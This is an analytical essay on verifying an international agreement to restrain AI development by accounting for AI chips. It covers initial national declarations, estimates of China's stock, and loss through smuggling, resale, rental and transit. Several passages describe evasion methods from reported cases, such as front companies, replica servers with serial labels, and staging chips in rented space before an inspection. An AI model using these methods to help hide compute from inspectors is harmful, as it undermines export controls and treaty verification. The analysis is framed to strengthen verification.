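Waiting can even let a state cheat faster. A state with 4,000 hidden H100s would need two years to finish the training run if it started today. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the state can obtain the improvements, it could wait eight months, train for about seven, and finish nine months earlier. During the wait, its chips would draw no power and show no suspicious activity.

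Any number written into a treaty would soon be out of date. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body lower the limit on unmonitored clusters immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

### Old and broken chips

Chips fail with age, so a missing stock shrinks, but far too slowly to offset better algorithms. Suppose 1,000 H100s disappear and a tenth of those still working fail each year. Today, 1,000 is about an eighth of the 7,900 needed for the year-long run. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the run would need 1,300 chips after one year, when 900 still work, and 220 after two years, when 810 still work. The loss would then be significant even if no more chips had been stolen. Five of every six working chips would have to fail each year to offset the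 improvement in algorithms.

A government with a secret data center might accept higher electricity bills and keep using chips that companies would retire, so inspectors couldn't write off missing chips just because they were commercially obsolete. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and would forbid owners to salvage or resell its parts without permission. The register would then overstate the number of working chips, but nobody could remove a chip from it just by claiming it was broken.

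### The 16-chip limit

Published proposals contain very different numbers. In 2023, Baker's sampling calculations treated 10,000 or 100,000 missing chips as a serious violation. A year later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned that inspectors might have to monitor sites of about 5,000 chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Much of the difference comes from how large a training run each proposal is meant to prevent:

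| Operations | Use of the threshold | H100s for 100 days | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California's rules for developers | 29,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ | Anthropic's proposed rules for developers | 2,900 | 790 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on training in the draft agreement | 290 | 79 |
| 10²³ | Draft's ban on further training of existing models | 29 | 8 |
| 10²² | Prior approval under the draft | 3 | 1 |

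Scher and colleagues' limit on unmonitored clusters implies a tolerance for missing chips, though they don't present it as one. Once more than 16 registered chips are missing, inspectors can no longer rule out that somebody has assembled an illegal cluster.

A tolerance of 16 chips would be almost impossible to meet. Suppose a country has a million H100s and its companies lose track of one in a thousand each year through clerical errors and ordinary theft. It would have 1,000 unaccounted chips, more than 60 times the limit, and to stay within the limit it would have to keep track of 99.998 percent of its stock. At that rate of loss, every country with more than 16,000 chips would exceed the limit every year. The country with a million chips would stay within a tolerance of 7,900.

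Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because it would affect few people. Individuals rarely own more than 16 H100s, and the draft counts separate machines as one cluster only if they share a building or a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, which ordinary internet service doesn't provide. A low limit also makes violations easy to prove, since an undeclared cluster of 24 chips is illegal whatever its owner does with it. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in 100 days without an illegal cluster would require coordinating about 18 small ones over slow connections. Finally, a low limit allows for better algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, a training run that needs 29,000 chips today would need only 16 in a little over four years.

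These are good reasons for a low limit on clusters, but they don't require an international alarm whenever 17 chips are missing. Operators at THORP ignored an instrument that had given more than 100 alarms, and chip inspectors who received hundreds of harmless reports a year might ignore those too. The parties could instead ask the owner to explain every missing chip, send inspectors when a country's total reached the hundreds, and demand an answer from its government when the total reached the thousands.

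Even 16 chips may be too many for some purposes. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would take six months to reach 10²³ operations, the level at which the draft bans further training of existing models. Such training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The scores don't show how many chips that stage took, so it isn't clear how much 16 chips could achieve.

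### Running models and doing research

A state that already has a dangerous model, or steals one, doesn't need to train anything. A thousand H100s would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But sixteen of them have enough memory for a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) at one byte each, so the thousand could run 62 copies, each working on many tasks at once. The copies could start work the day the chips arrived, so inspectors would have no 100-day training run to interrupt. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training and want it to stop before such a model exists. They write that if one did exist, the agreement would also have to control the running of models, with more invasive measures.

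Research has no clear threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. By that formula, a secret laboratory with a leading company's researchers and a tenth of its research chips would progress 35 percent as fast as the company, and with a hundredth of the chips, 13 percent as fast. The formula probably overestimates the progress of small laboratories, because AI systems now do part of the research labor and need chips of their own, and because a small laboratory can't test algorithms that pay off only in large runs. Still, it suggests that a few hundred missing chips could do more harm if good researchers used them for research than if they were used for a slow training run.

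For chips that inspectors can visit, separate limits for each use make sense. Dean and Larsen would have companies report how much of their computing goes to improving models and how much to serving customers. They think strict auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, that error equals the computing of 60,000 chips, about twice the 29,000 in the training example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physically restricting chips by putting them in groups of, say, 128, with outside connections fast enough to deliver a model's answers but too slow for large training runs across many groups. A thief could install faster connections, so inspectors would have to judge missing chips by their most dangerous possible use.

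## The first declaration of how many chips a country holds

Inspectors can detect that a chip is missing only if it was registered first. By the end of 2025, before any international register existed, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. When a restraint agreement took effect, each state would have to find and declare the chips on its territory. Inspectors would use the declared total as their starting inventory, though it may be the least reliable number in the system.

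### Why later counts would not correct it

Suppose a state holds 2 million chips but declares 1.9 million and keeps the other 100,000 in a building that inspectors don't know about. At the first stocktaking, the inspectors expect 1.9 million chips and find 1.9 million. The gap is zero and stays zero every year after that, because the hidden chips appear in neither the book inventory nor the physical inventory.

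An overstated declaration, by contrast, would be exposed by the first count. If the state had declared 2.1 million chips by including orders that never arrived, the count would come up 100,000 short. This careless error would look like theft, even though deliberately leaving chips out of the declaration would produce no discrepancy.

The hidden 100,000 chips are only 5 percent of the stock of 2 million, but they are more than three times the 29,000 H100s that could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The parties would have to know the size of the stock to within 1.5 percent to bring the uncertainty below 29,000 chips. 7,900 chips could finish the same run in a year, and bringing the uncertainty below that number would require knowing the stock to within 0.4 percent, which no outsider can come close to doing today.

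### Estimating the world's stock from outside

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have sold, so outsiders estimate sales from revenue. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price per chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimated that revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each but 4.2 million at $30,000. A $5,000 difference in the assumed price therefore changes the estimate by about 800,000 chips.

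For Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, the model's estimate was 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million implied by Huang's figures. Huang said 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. An official who counted the same way would declare twice as many Blackwell chips as the country holds.

Google's stock is harder to estimate because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and doesn't disclose how many it has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates them at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most of its 90 percent ranges is about twice the bottom. The world total of 20 million also leaves out smaller manufacturers, which probably account for less than a tenth of the stock, and includes chips that owners have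 since retired.

That total is already badly out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the companies it tracks combined had sold by the end of 2025. This would put the world's stock above 43 million before counting other manufacturers' 2026 sales.

With sales growing this fast, the parties would also have to agree on an exact date and on who declares the chips in transit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that a chip starts running about three months after its sale, which would mean that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million would have been in crates, trucks and unfinished data centers. Nvidia ships about 63,000 H100-equivalents a day at its 2026 pace, so if sellers and buyers disagreed by one day about when ownership passed, the error could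 be twice the 29,000 in the training example.

Much of this uncertainty exists only because the records are private. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and inspectors with access to its ledgers and serial numbers could replace Epoch AI's estimate with a nearly exact count. But Nvidia doesn't always know where a chip went after the first buyer, so the parties could establish a world total much more easily than a total for each country.

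### What China holds

Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives an October 2026 estimate of national shares, based on customs records and domestic production. By that estimate, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can't separate AI chips from ordinary ones because their product codes cover all processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*.

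A range for China follows from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose figures imply that China had bought legally or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggling added somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The total would then be between 1.5 and 2.8 million, even if the 1.2 million were exactly right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

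| Origin | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips to its 1.2 million gives nearly the same total, about 1.9 million. The two totals are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that China's AI industry seems to need, also came to 2.8 million. It is a more independent check, although its author calls the method less precise than counting chips.

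Many of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in Southeast Asia, so if every state declared the chips on its own territory, the host countries would declare them, not China. That works as long as every host country has signed, but if one hasn't, Chinese companies could be using a large stock of chips that nobody has declared.

One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The figure is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if the official meant operations on 16-bit numbers, but only 800,000 if the official meant 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. A declaration in that form would leave 800,000 H100-equivalents in doubt even if it were honest. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on Chinese computing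 clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque.

### Chips made in China

Inspectors could check a country's imports against the records of foreign sellers. The main records of chips that China makes itself are in China, and outside estimates vary widely. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, made 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Epoch AI trusts the higher figure, partly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch converts Huawei's 2025 output to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 450,000 to 620,000.

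An obvious way to estimate production is to ask how much silicon the factories can process. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, used all its advanced capacity for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and it is no use in an AI chip without fast memory beside it. Memory is what Huawei lacks, so Epoch AI based its forecast for 2026 on the supply of memory:

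| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, though the mix of memory is less certain. The method also depends on knowing how much memory Huawei had hoarded or smuggled, which a dishonest declaration would leave out.

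Many of the chips Huawei sold as its own contained foreign parts. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. US export rules bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, which obtained them through intermediaries. TSMC's books would therefore show sales to some other customer, so an inspector who searched them for Huawei's name would miss the dies, as would one who looked only at the output of Chinese factories.

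A declaration that covers only finished chips also leaves out loose dies and memory, so a state could truthfully declare every chip it had and assemble more the following month. Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2026 Huawei had enough foreign memory in reserve for those 430,000 chips, all of them 910Cs. They would equal roughly 330,000 H100s, or eleven times the 29,000 in the training example. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this reserve during 2026, but a state preparing to sign an agreement might build another. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring memory production, die production, packaging and server assembly. This would catch new components, but the opening declaration would have to include parts already in a warehouse.

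The first declaration should also count unsold chips. The Chinese designer Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and selling 117,436, so an inspector who counted only sales would miss about 10,000 chips.

### Whether to admit to smuggled chips

A government that knows of smuggled chips on its territory faces risks whether or not it declares them. Listing them would make the initial record accurate, but investigators could use the serial numbers to trace the chips to the original buyers and then to the middlemen, whom the United States could prosecute. The United States might also demand the chips back or punish the companies that hold them. In China, the admission would cause less trouble domestically because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there.

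Leaving the smuggled chips out of the declaration would avoid a scandal at first. But the government could never move them into a declared data center without revealing that its declaration was false, so it would have to destroy them or keep hiding them. Chips that a cloud company had bought to serve ordinary customers would become a secret stockpile only because nobody wanted to explain where they came from. The omission might also be discovered. American investigators could compile the serial numbers of smuggled chips from Nvidia's records and criminal cases, keep the list to themselves, and check how many of those chips China declared. Inspectors caught North Korea in a similar way, by comparing its declaration with evidence that North Korea did not control.

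The government might instead say that private companies had hidden the chips from it. This could well be true, since a company that fears confiscation has good reason to hide them. The claim is harder to believe when the buyers are close to the state. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts with uncredentialed suppliers, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Even so, a ministry might have no central list of their purchases.

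Inspectors who found undeclared chips could not tell at once whether the government had lied or had been deceived. The number of chips would be one clue, because a government can plausibly overlook 50 chips at a small company but not 10,000 in a building with its own electrical substation. Another clue would be whether the government registered the chips promptly and let inspectors question the owner.

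### An amnesty and its costs

The parties could encourage honest declarations by agreeing on an amnesty, a period in which anyone could register a chip without explaining how they got it. South Africa's uranium declaration proved sound even though the government was still hiding its former bomb program, which suggests that a country can declare its stock accurately without disclosing everything about its past. China could promise not to confiscate its companies' chips, but only the United States could promise not to use the declarations in its export-control cases.

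American prosecutors would have to give up some of those cases, and companies that had obeyed the rules would see competitors keep illegally bought chips. Rumors of an amnesty could also increase smuggling, since chips smuggled in before it took effect would become legal. Limiting the offer to chips that were in the country before negotiations began would reduce this effect, though smugglers rarely keep reliable import papers to show when a chip arrived.

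A long amnesty would be dangerous because the owner of a large unregistered cluster could finish a forbidden training run before the deadline. Owners of large clusters would have to register them within days or keep them switched off, while small owners could have months. The parties would also need to make clear that they would not repeat the offer, or owners might wait for the next one.

An amnesty on these terms would probably be worthwhile. A smuggled chip in a monitored data center threatens the agreement less than one that nobody can find. The main drawback is that an amnesty would weaken export controls, but these would matter less under a working agreement. The closest provision in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a compensation program, though compensation alone would not reassure an owner who expected to go to prison. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep them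 in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Buying 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, which a large government could easily afford.

### The draft agreement's plan for a baseline

In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues propose that each state search for chips that its own companies and citizens failed to report, and that the other parties check that the state itself is hiding nothing. Owners would have to report every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Governments would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

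Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales records, to protect trade secrets. They could use a sample to check whether the listed sales are real, but not to detect a sale that someone removed before handing over the list. For that, they would need at least the full set of serial numbers, though customers' names could stay hidden.

The largest clusters would come first:

| Clusters above this size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registering them | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10²⁴ operations |
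|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The last column assumes training with 8-bit numbers at half the rated speed. The registration deadlines are close to these training times, so a cluster just above each size that started a forbidden run on the first day would have to register shortly before the run finished. A developer who had started earlier, or who linked several small clusters, could still finish before the deadline.

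On the first day, inspectors would go to the biggest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. These sites could keep operating under monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to secure facilities, and foreign inspectors would accompany the major transfers. The inspectors could then record each chip's serial number on arrival.

Electricity use would help inspectors find large unreported sites. They would visit places with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to check that nobody had turned them into data centers. Scher and colleagues don't count on electricity data for clusters of 1,000 or fewer chips. According to the notes to the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, and those below 100 may be quite difficult.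 It is unclear how hard it would be to find clusters of 1,000.

According to the same notes, a staged timetable gives states more opportunity to hide chips. They would probably have the greatest opportunity before the timetable begins, because a government could use the months of treaty negotiation to break up a large cluster and scatter the pieces. The parties could limit this by starting from sales and location records that predate the talks and asking owners to explain every move since.

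### Which errors each source would catch

Each kind of evidence would expose some errors in a declaration and miss others:

| Evidence | Would expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Known buyers who leave out purchases | Resold chips, buyers under false names |
| Owners' reports | Resold chips in honest hands | Chips that their owners hide |
| Electricity data | Large undeclared sites in operation | Small sites, chips in storage |
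| Customs data | Shipments that only one country recorded | Goods mislabeled at both ends |
| Memory and die records | Chips made off the books | Hidden stocks of components |
| Gathering chips at declared sites | Chips that exist only on paper | Chips that nobody brings in |

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap resembles the shipper-receiver difference in nuclear accounts, and it is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Comparing customs records would not reveal smuggling if the smugglers used the same false label in both countries.

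Several of these sources can fail together. If a shell company buys chips under a false pretext, its name goes into the seller's records and probably onto the customs forms as well, so comparing the two wouldn't expose the deception. Estimates of components can be circular. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes using Epoch AI's own estimates of chip sales to calculate how much memory and silicon the industry used. The only independent check is a comparison of the result with other analysts' estimates of supply. Electricity data don't depend on paperwork, but neither they nor satellite images would reveal 20,000 chips sitting in crates. To find those, inspectors would need the seller's records or someone who had seen the crates.

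When two sources are independent, inspectors can use them to estimate how many chips both have missed. Statisticians use this method to check censuses. Suppose owners report 1.8 million chips, inspectors trace 1.6 million through sales records, and 1.5 million appear on both lists. The owners reported 1.5 million of the 1.6 million chips in the sales records, or about 94 percent. If they reported the same share of all chips, the country holds 1.8 million ÷ 0.9375, or 1.92 million. The two lists together contain 1.9 million different chips, so about 20,000 are on neither.

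A cheating state would try to defeat this calculation by hiding chips that are also missing from the sales records, such as smuggled ones. The lists would then no longer be independent, and the true number of undeclared chips could be far higher than 20,000.

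## How chips leave the books through smuggling, resale and loss

A chip that its owner has declared honestly can still go missing later. Smugglers take some chips, and owners sell, rent out, repair or scrap many more in ordinary business. Some of these changes would make a count of the chips differ from the register, but others would not, including renting, which probably gives Chinese companies most of their restricted foreign computing power.

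### Eight causes

The table assumes a register that lists every chip's serial number, owner and location but depends on owners to report changes:

| Cause | Entry in the register | What an inspector finds | Would the government know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling through a front company | Chip at the front company's site | An empty rack, or a replica | Only if it investigates or takes part |
| Unreported legal resale | Chip with its first owner | An invoice | From tax or customs records, if it looks |
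| Gray-market brokers | Chip with the last owner who reported | No chip, and perhaps no company | Rarely |
| Lease or remote rental | Correct | The chip, running | Only if cloud companies identify their customers |
| Storage and transit | Chip at the sender, the receiver, both or neither | Crates, or nothing yet | Partly, if the chip crosses a border |
| Return or repair | The original chip | A gap, or a chip with another number | Only from the owner |
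| Scrapping | Chip still present, or removed as destroyed | Nothing | Only from the owner or the recycler |
| Clerical error | Wrong number, site or quantity | The chip, under a different entry | No, until somebody checks |

### Front companies

A front company buys chips for a customer whose name it conceals. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the front company is usually in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia, and ships the chips on to China, sometimes labeled as other goods. The seller's records accurately show a permitted buyer in a permitted country, but they omit the real customer.

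The best-known American case involves Super Micro, a U.S. company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that many of them went to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

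The press release doesn't give the number of chips, but we can estimate it roughly from the price in another smuggling case. Grunewald and Fist describe servers with 2,400 H100s that cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. The $510 million of servers held Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026), and both are at least as fast as the H100. Those few weeks of shipments would therefore provide at least a third of the computing power of the 29,000 H100s in the 100-day training example.

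Prosecutors also allege that the defendants tried to defeat inspections by setting out thousands of non-working replica servers in places where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Some of the replicas carried serial-number labels. Super Micro's compliance staff did an audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department planned a later inspection. An inspector who only counted servers and read labels might have found nothing missing, but switching on a single server would have exposed a room full of replicas.

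The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea doesn't establish the guilt of the other two. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the court has postponed his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). When prosecutors announced the charges, the manager was a fugitive and Super Micro itself had not been accused of wrongdoing.

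Outsiders might have become suspicious without visiting a warehouse. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that the buyer was reportedly a company in Bangkok, and that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Inspectors with a register could make the same comparison for every owner. If the chips listed at a site need more electricity than it can supply, some of them are not running there.

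In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of lying about the final destination of AI servers worth $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia. Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, reports that Alan Wei, an executive at the Singaporean company Aperia, pleaded not guilty in a fraud case there. Prosecutors accuse Wei and three others of misrepresenting themselves to obtain servers with Nvidia chips and then rerouting the servers to China. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, so if the charges are true, official partner status did not rule out smuggling.

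The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces conspiracy charges in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals over exports of Nvidia chips. Its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* covers three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship to China through Thailand. The charges in both cases were unproven when announced.

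The governments involved may know very little about such shipments. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that one American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The responsible agency's enforcement budget was about $55 million a year, while smugglers had made an estimated $140 million in profit from three reported cases. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limit what American officials can investigate inside China. The Chinese government could find out more, but selling these chips is legal there, so the police have no obvious reason to investigate.

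### How many chips smugglers take

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from reported cases.

Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes. For the first, they assumed that roughly 38 to 150 small sellers obtain chips from resellers abroad, each handling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. For the second, they assumed that one to ten cloud companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them. The model repeatedly draws values from these ranges and records the totals. They gave a 75 percent chance to the first route operating alone, 20 percent to both operating together, and 5 percent to the whole framework being wrong.

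Multiplying the assumptions for the first route shows why the range is so wide. The lowest values, 38 sellers with 17 chips a month each, give about 7,800 chips a year. The highest values give 1.8 million. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers with 130 chips a month each, give 117,000, fairly close to the published median.

The weakest part of the calculation is the number of chips sold per seller. Grunewald and Fist found that sellers in news reports sold about 200 chips a year on average, and they used that figure as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold 15,000 chips. They set the top of the range much higher because journalists had also described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the press may have missed the largest smugglers. They concede that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

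Two other pieces of evidence support a large number. A search of three Chinese websites found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some of the listings were probably fake, but the biggest deals are unlikely to appear on a public website. Smuggled chips also cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and buyers received them within weeks. Prices would probably have been higher if smugglers had been struggling to find supplies.

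This trade has been hard to forecast. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year is 11 times as high. It is also nearly five times the 29,000 chips in the training example, though the smuggled chips were for many separate buyers.

In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 put the share at 52 percent, with more than two-thirds of that computing power rented abroad. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggling alone supplied 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent.

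### Resale and brokers

Companies have good reasons to resell chips, such as upgrading to a newer model or going out of business. If the seller doesn't report the sale, the register still lists the chip at the old address, and an inspector who goes there will find an invoice for the sale but no chip. The buyer's data center will contain a chip that isn't listed there. If both sites are in the same country, the two errors cancel and the national total is right, though the count for each site is wrong. If the buyer is abroad, the seller's country has a shortfall and the buyer's has a surplus, and inspectors have to compare both registers to see that the same chip accounts for both.

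Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would make owners report to the US government when they sell or move more than 100 controlled chips in three months and a foreign location or company is involved. The report would list each chip's serial number, its new owner and location, and whether the owner has declared it lost. The threshold spares small owners a lot of paperwork, but an owner could sell 400 chips a year, 100 each quarter, without reporting any of them. A hundred such owners could send 40,000 chips a year to unrecorded addresses. That may be acceptable for export control, where officials mainly want to find large smuggling networks. A restraint agreement would need a much lower threshold, or a requirement to report every transfer.

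Chips can also change hands several times before anyone notices. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's list of first buyers would place those chips with an American company.

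Gray-market brokers lengthen the chain. They trade outside the manufacturer's authorized channels, and their sales can be legal where they take place even if the chip was exported illegally. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, the AI developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an investigator working from the manufacturer's records would have had little reason to look at either supplier.

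The last owner in the register may no longer exist by the time an inspector reaches it. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but Grunewald and Fist note that uncovering what it did can take years. Much of the smuggling goes through brokers, so the total number of chips that have passed through them is probably close to the smuggling estimates, and the two figures shouldn't be added.

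Brokers may also separate a chip from its server. Chinese retailers have advertised servers from Chinese manufacturers containing banned Nvidia chips, which suggests smugglers bring some chips into China as loose modules or cards for assembly there. A register that listed only servers could not trace those chips.

### Rented chips are all where they should be

A cloud company buys chips, installs them in its data center and sells access over the internet to customers who may be in another country and never see the hardware. If an inspector asks for a particular chip, the operator can show it in the correct rack, switched on and running a customer's work. The count is correct, and no location check, on site or remote, would reveal a problem.

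Renting Chinese companies remote access to chips is generally legal under American export rules as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, as Grunewald explains. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Some in Washington do not accept the distinction between renting chips and smuggling them. Senator Tim Scott called it unacceptable that Chinese developers reportedly use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

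ChinaTalk's central estimate is that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, 35 times the 29,000 in the training example. Suppose a developer rents 29,000 H100s in a country that has signed a restraint agreement, lies about the purpose and trains a forbidden model for 100 days. Inspectors could count the chips every day and find none missing. The developer would then download the model. With a trillion parameters at one byte each, it would take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in less than 15 minutes.

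Adding a column for the user wouldn't solve this. The 90-day updates in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be far too slow, because cloud customers can come and go within an hour. The rule that Grunewald and Fist drafted covers only changes of owner or location, so it leaves out loans and leases. A cloud company's billing records would be more useful, but a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller, and an inspector may not be able to identify the customer from the name on the bill. The host government would know who the customers are only if it required cloud companies to find out.

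The agreement could make the host country responsible for any forbidden training on its territory, whoever pays for the chips. Governments would then have a strong reason to make cloud companies check their customers. But to detect the training itself, inspectors would need to verify what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet do this.

### Warehouses and shipments

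Chips in transit would complicate every later count as well as the first declaration. The sender may remove a chip from its account on the day of dispatch while the receiver adds it only after unpacking, leaving it in neither account in between. If every receiver recorded its deliveries a week late, about 440,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the accounts at Nvidia's 2026 pace, without any wrongdoing.

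As in nuclear accounting, inspectors could use serial numbers to match each shipment with its receipt. Most shipments that initially lacked a matching receipt would get one within weeks, without intervention. A government could confirm some foreign shipments from customs records, but it would have no similar records for domestic ones.

Smugglers can also keep chips in a warehouse or data center temporarily in case someone inspects them. In the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, the chips went first to rented space in a Malaysian data center, in case Nvidia's staff came to check, and left for China some weeks later. Grunewald and Fist take this account from The Information, a technology news site that interviewed smugglers and Nvidia employees. An inspector who visited during those weeks would have found every chip, genuine and correctly labeled. Only a visit after the chips had left could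 have revealed the loss, and the buyer had no reason to expect one.

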